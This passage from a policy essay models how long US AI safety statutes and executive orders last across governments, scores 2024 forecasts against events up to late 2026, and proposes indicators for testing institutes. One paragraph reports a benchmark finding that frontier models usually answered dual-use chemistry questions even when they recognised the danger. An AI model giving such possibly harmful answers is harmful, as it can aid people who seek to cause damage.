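| None | 0 | 72 | 8 |
| Illustrative rate | 0.10 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Based on Hassabis | 0.28 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Based on Legg | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the rate based on Legg's estimate, durability is worth almost nothing, and a campaigner should choose whatever can start soonest. At the rate based on Hassabis's, a statute is better than an order only if it arrives within about a year of the order. With an 18-month wait before it takes effect, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, a statute would lose 2% of its policy-years if policies never became obsolete, but 35% at this rate.

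### Why decades can still matter

The value of g is uncertain, and even a small chance of slow progress greatly changes the estimate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rate based on Hassabis is right and a 20% chance that the policy never becomes obsolete. The statute then yields 0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 72, or about 17 policy-years, and the order yields 3.7. About 84% of the statute's total comes from the case where the policy never becomes obsolete. So someone who thinks that AGI will probably arrive soon can still have good reason to work on a statute.

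That argument is weaker if policy matters more when progress is fast. If a policy-year is worth 10 units in the fast scenario and 1 in the slow one, the statute is worth 42 units and the order 22, so the statute's advantage is again about two to one.

It is easy to overestimate the statute's value at about 141 units, instead of 42, by multiplying the average value of a year (8.2 units) by the average number of policy-years (17). MacAskill and colleagues warn that the expected value of a product is not usually the product of the expected values. The estimate V = Δp × Y × v is safe only if the value of a year does not depend on the number of policy-years. Otherwise, the calculation has to be done separately for each scenario.

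Many policies might also remain useful when AGI arrives. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents could do the most good once they have built AGI, and a law that gives testers access to models could matter most in the months before. The arrival of AGI is therefore a poor proxy for the obsolescence of these policies, and the true g could be far lower than the forecasts suggest.

If most of the danger comes in one short period, whether the policy is in force then matters more than the number of policy-years. Leaving obsolescence aside, the statute keeps 93% of its effect after five years and 76% after 20, while the order has a 60% chance of still being in force after five years and an 8% chance after 20. The two are almost equal after one year. Durability is therefore valuable if the dangerous period comes after the next inauguration, even only a few years after.

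### What the estimate leaves out

A bad law can last as long as a good one. If Congress passed a weak statute that overrode stronger state laws, the formula would give 72 policy-years of harm. If a proposed law has a 75% chance of helping and a 25% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is half that of a law certain to provide the same benefit. This uncertainty is a reason to favour laws that are easy to correct, even though the formula alone would give them a lower value for that reason.

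A policy can also turn people against it. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports a fear inside AI companies that voters and politicians will come to see warnings about catastrophe as opposition to Trump. If one party targeted a safety law and the half-life of the law's effect fell from 50 years to 15, the law would yield about 22 policy-years instead of 72. An ambitious law passed on a party-line vote could therefore achieve less than a modest one with bipartisan support.

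A short-lived policy can shape later ones. California and New York, for example, reused the computing threshold from Biden's executive order on AI. An estimate that counts only the months the order was in force misses this influence, which is hard to measure because the states might have chosen a similar threshold anyway.

The most serious difficulty is uncertainty about which party would be better for safety. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" in mid-September 2026, according to Basu, and about two weeks later signed an accord meant to keep AI systems under control. His administration had already used export controls to force two models out of public access, which Biden's never did. Nobody knows whether a Democratic president would have done the same.

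Suppose electing one party has a 60% chance of raising the statute's probability of adoption by 0.3 and a 40% chance of lowering it by 0.3. The expected Δp is then 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. The choice of party makes a large difference in either case, but because the direction is uncertain, electing this party adds only about 4 policy-years in expectation, compared with 22 if it were certain to raise the probability by 0.3.

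### How the forecasts of 2024 turned out

Forecasts from around the 2024 US election give some idea of how well anyone can estimate Δp. Brookings published one before the vote and another, *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024), just after it. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety rules, published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, argued that the two parties were closer on AI than many commentators thought. Evenett, Fritz and Giardini wrote *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside* (2025) for the business school IMD three days before Trump took office.

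| Forecast | Forecaster | What happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump will repeal Biden's order | Brookings, Center for AI Policy | Trump revoked it on his first day | Right |
| The reporting duty will end with the order | Brookings | It did | Right |
| Repeal could disrupt or even end the safety institute's testing | Center for AI Policy | The institute still tests models, but has lost leaders and stopped publishing its reports | Wrong on ending, undecided on disruption |
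| Trump will keep or tighten chip controls on China | Brookings, Evenett and colleagues | The controls remain, but with looser rules on sales and tighter ones on remote access | Right on keeping, mostly wrong on tightening |
| States will do more | Center for AI Policy, Evenett and colleagues, Air Street Press | California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws | Right |
| Federal law will override some state laws | Brookings | Attempts in Congress failed | Undecided until 2029 |
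| Voluntary commitments could become the main form of oversight | Center for AI Policy | Trump signed a voluntary accord, but also used export controls | Mostly right |
| Musk will want some oversight | Air Street Press | He lobbied against new restrictions, but his company signed the accord | Undecided |

The forecasters did best where Trump had made a specific promise, such as repealing Biden's order, or where a trend was already under way. Evenett and colleagues noted that 45 states had considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 113 of them. They expected businesses and Republican leaders in Congress to respond by pushing for a federal standard, which happened within months. Since the states were already active, their later laws are weak evidence that they were reacting to Trump.

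The clearest failure of prediction was on chip controls. In November 2024 Brookings thought the new administration was likely to strengthen them further. The administration halted some exports in April 2025 but reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of 879,868 fairly advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) adds that the Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military.

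China received fewer of Nvidia's H200 chips than the US government had allowed because the Chinese government restricted imports, which none of the forecasters had predicted. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), China imposed the restrictions to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia then stopped shipping them.

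Brookings was right about one weakness in the controls, which did not stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through cloud services. The Trump administration moved to block this in November 2026, two years after the forecast. Anyone who scored the forecast a month earlier would have marked it entirely wrong.

The safety institute is hard to score because it survived in a weaker form. It got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August and that officials later asked its staff to answer informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others think a closer link to the president could bring more money.

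Air Street Press was right that AI companies had little wish to see the institute closed. One reason it gave was that a company can defend itself better after an accident if the government has tested its model. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Forecasters also overestimated Elon Musk as a moderating influence. The Center for AI Policy called him an important exception among Trump's technology allies because he had supported California's SB 1047. But *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Iwayemi, 2026) records that he left his post as a government adviser in May 2025. In September 2026, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang separately called the White House to oppose regulation. A proposed federal oversight body then disappeared from the administration's plans, according to *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026).

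This may have been the industry body described in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, in which case the plan was already in trouble before the calls. Zuckerberg seems to have had more influence than Musk on what came next. He proposed the September accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign.

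The forecasts' biggest omission was the Trump administration's request to examine frontier models before release. The Center for AI Policy expected minimal federal oversight in the immediate future. This was right for more than a year, until the administration changed its policy in response to Anthropic's Mythos model. A forecaster in 2024 could hardly have predicted that model, but could have given some probability to a frightening AI development and said how Trump might react.

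None of the forecasts gave probabilities, so it is impossible to say how good they were overall. "Could disrupt or even eliminate" is compatible with almost any outcome. The Brier score, a standard measure, is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who had given a 90% chance that Trump would tighten rules on chip sales to China would score 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Someone who had given a 20% chance that he would close the safety institute would so far score 0.04.

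These few forecasts covered only two years and a president who had already served a term. Estimates of how an unknown president would affect AI policy in 2040 deserve much less confidence, so any Δp for a party in 2040 should be close to zero. It is easier to estimate how a statute or a budget would fare under a range of governments, because that does not require knowing who will win.

### What to track across governments

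Better estimates will require the same measurements before and after each change of government. A policy's statutory basis and support from both parties mostly help to estimate how long it will last, while its budget, staff and enforcement help to estimate how much it achieves each year. The testing institutes are a good place to start, since Britain and the United States both have one.

| Indicator | United States, late 2026 | United Kingdom, late 2026 |
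|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | None; a House committee has approved a bill | None |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Staff | No permanent director since July | More than 100 technical experts |
| Cross-party votes | Unanimous in committee | No bill to vote on |
| Enforcement actions | None; testing is voluntary | None; testing is voluntary |

In June 2026, a committee voted on a bill to put the American centre into law. Observers should record which duties any such law includes, because a law that only establishes an office lets the next government decide what the office does.

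The same bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits later spending, so observers should track how much Congress actually provides each year. They should also compare that amount with the number and cost of the models that need testing, since a constant budget could pay for less of the necessary testing over time.

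The American centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, became acting director. A count of employees would miss this instability. Counting the technical experts who stay through a change of government would be more informative, because their experience is hard to replace.

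A unanimous vote by both parties is encouraging, but it can mean that members have put off the difficult questions. The committee postponed a decision on the centre's funding, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Votes on harder questions, such as funding or penalties for companies, are better evidence of whether both parties would defend a policy. It also matters whether members vote the same way after their own party takes the White House.

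To track enforcement of state and European laws, observers can count incident reports, investigations, fines, and models that companies delayed or changed after a test. Fines could fall because companies are complying or because officials have stopped looking, so the number of investigations matters too. For chip controls, the useful figures are the share of requests that officials approve and the share of approved chips that buyers receive, which differed widely in 2026.

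Publications are a less reliable indicator. The American centre had stopped publishing its own reports, but in October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test the two had developed together, with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

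The partnership behind DualChem began in February 2025, and the result appeared 20 months later, after two name changes. A researcher who credited each publication to the government in office at the time could easily credit the wrong one. It would be better to record when officials started and finished each project, and whether a new government changed it in between.

The United States will hold only five presidential inaugurations between 2027 and 2046, too few to estimate reliably how a change of president affects AI policy, even with good records. The states can provide more cases, because they elect governors separately and several now have their own AI laws. If researchers start recording state budgets, staff and enforcement before the next elections, they could compare states that narrowly elected governors of different parties, as they have done for other policies.
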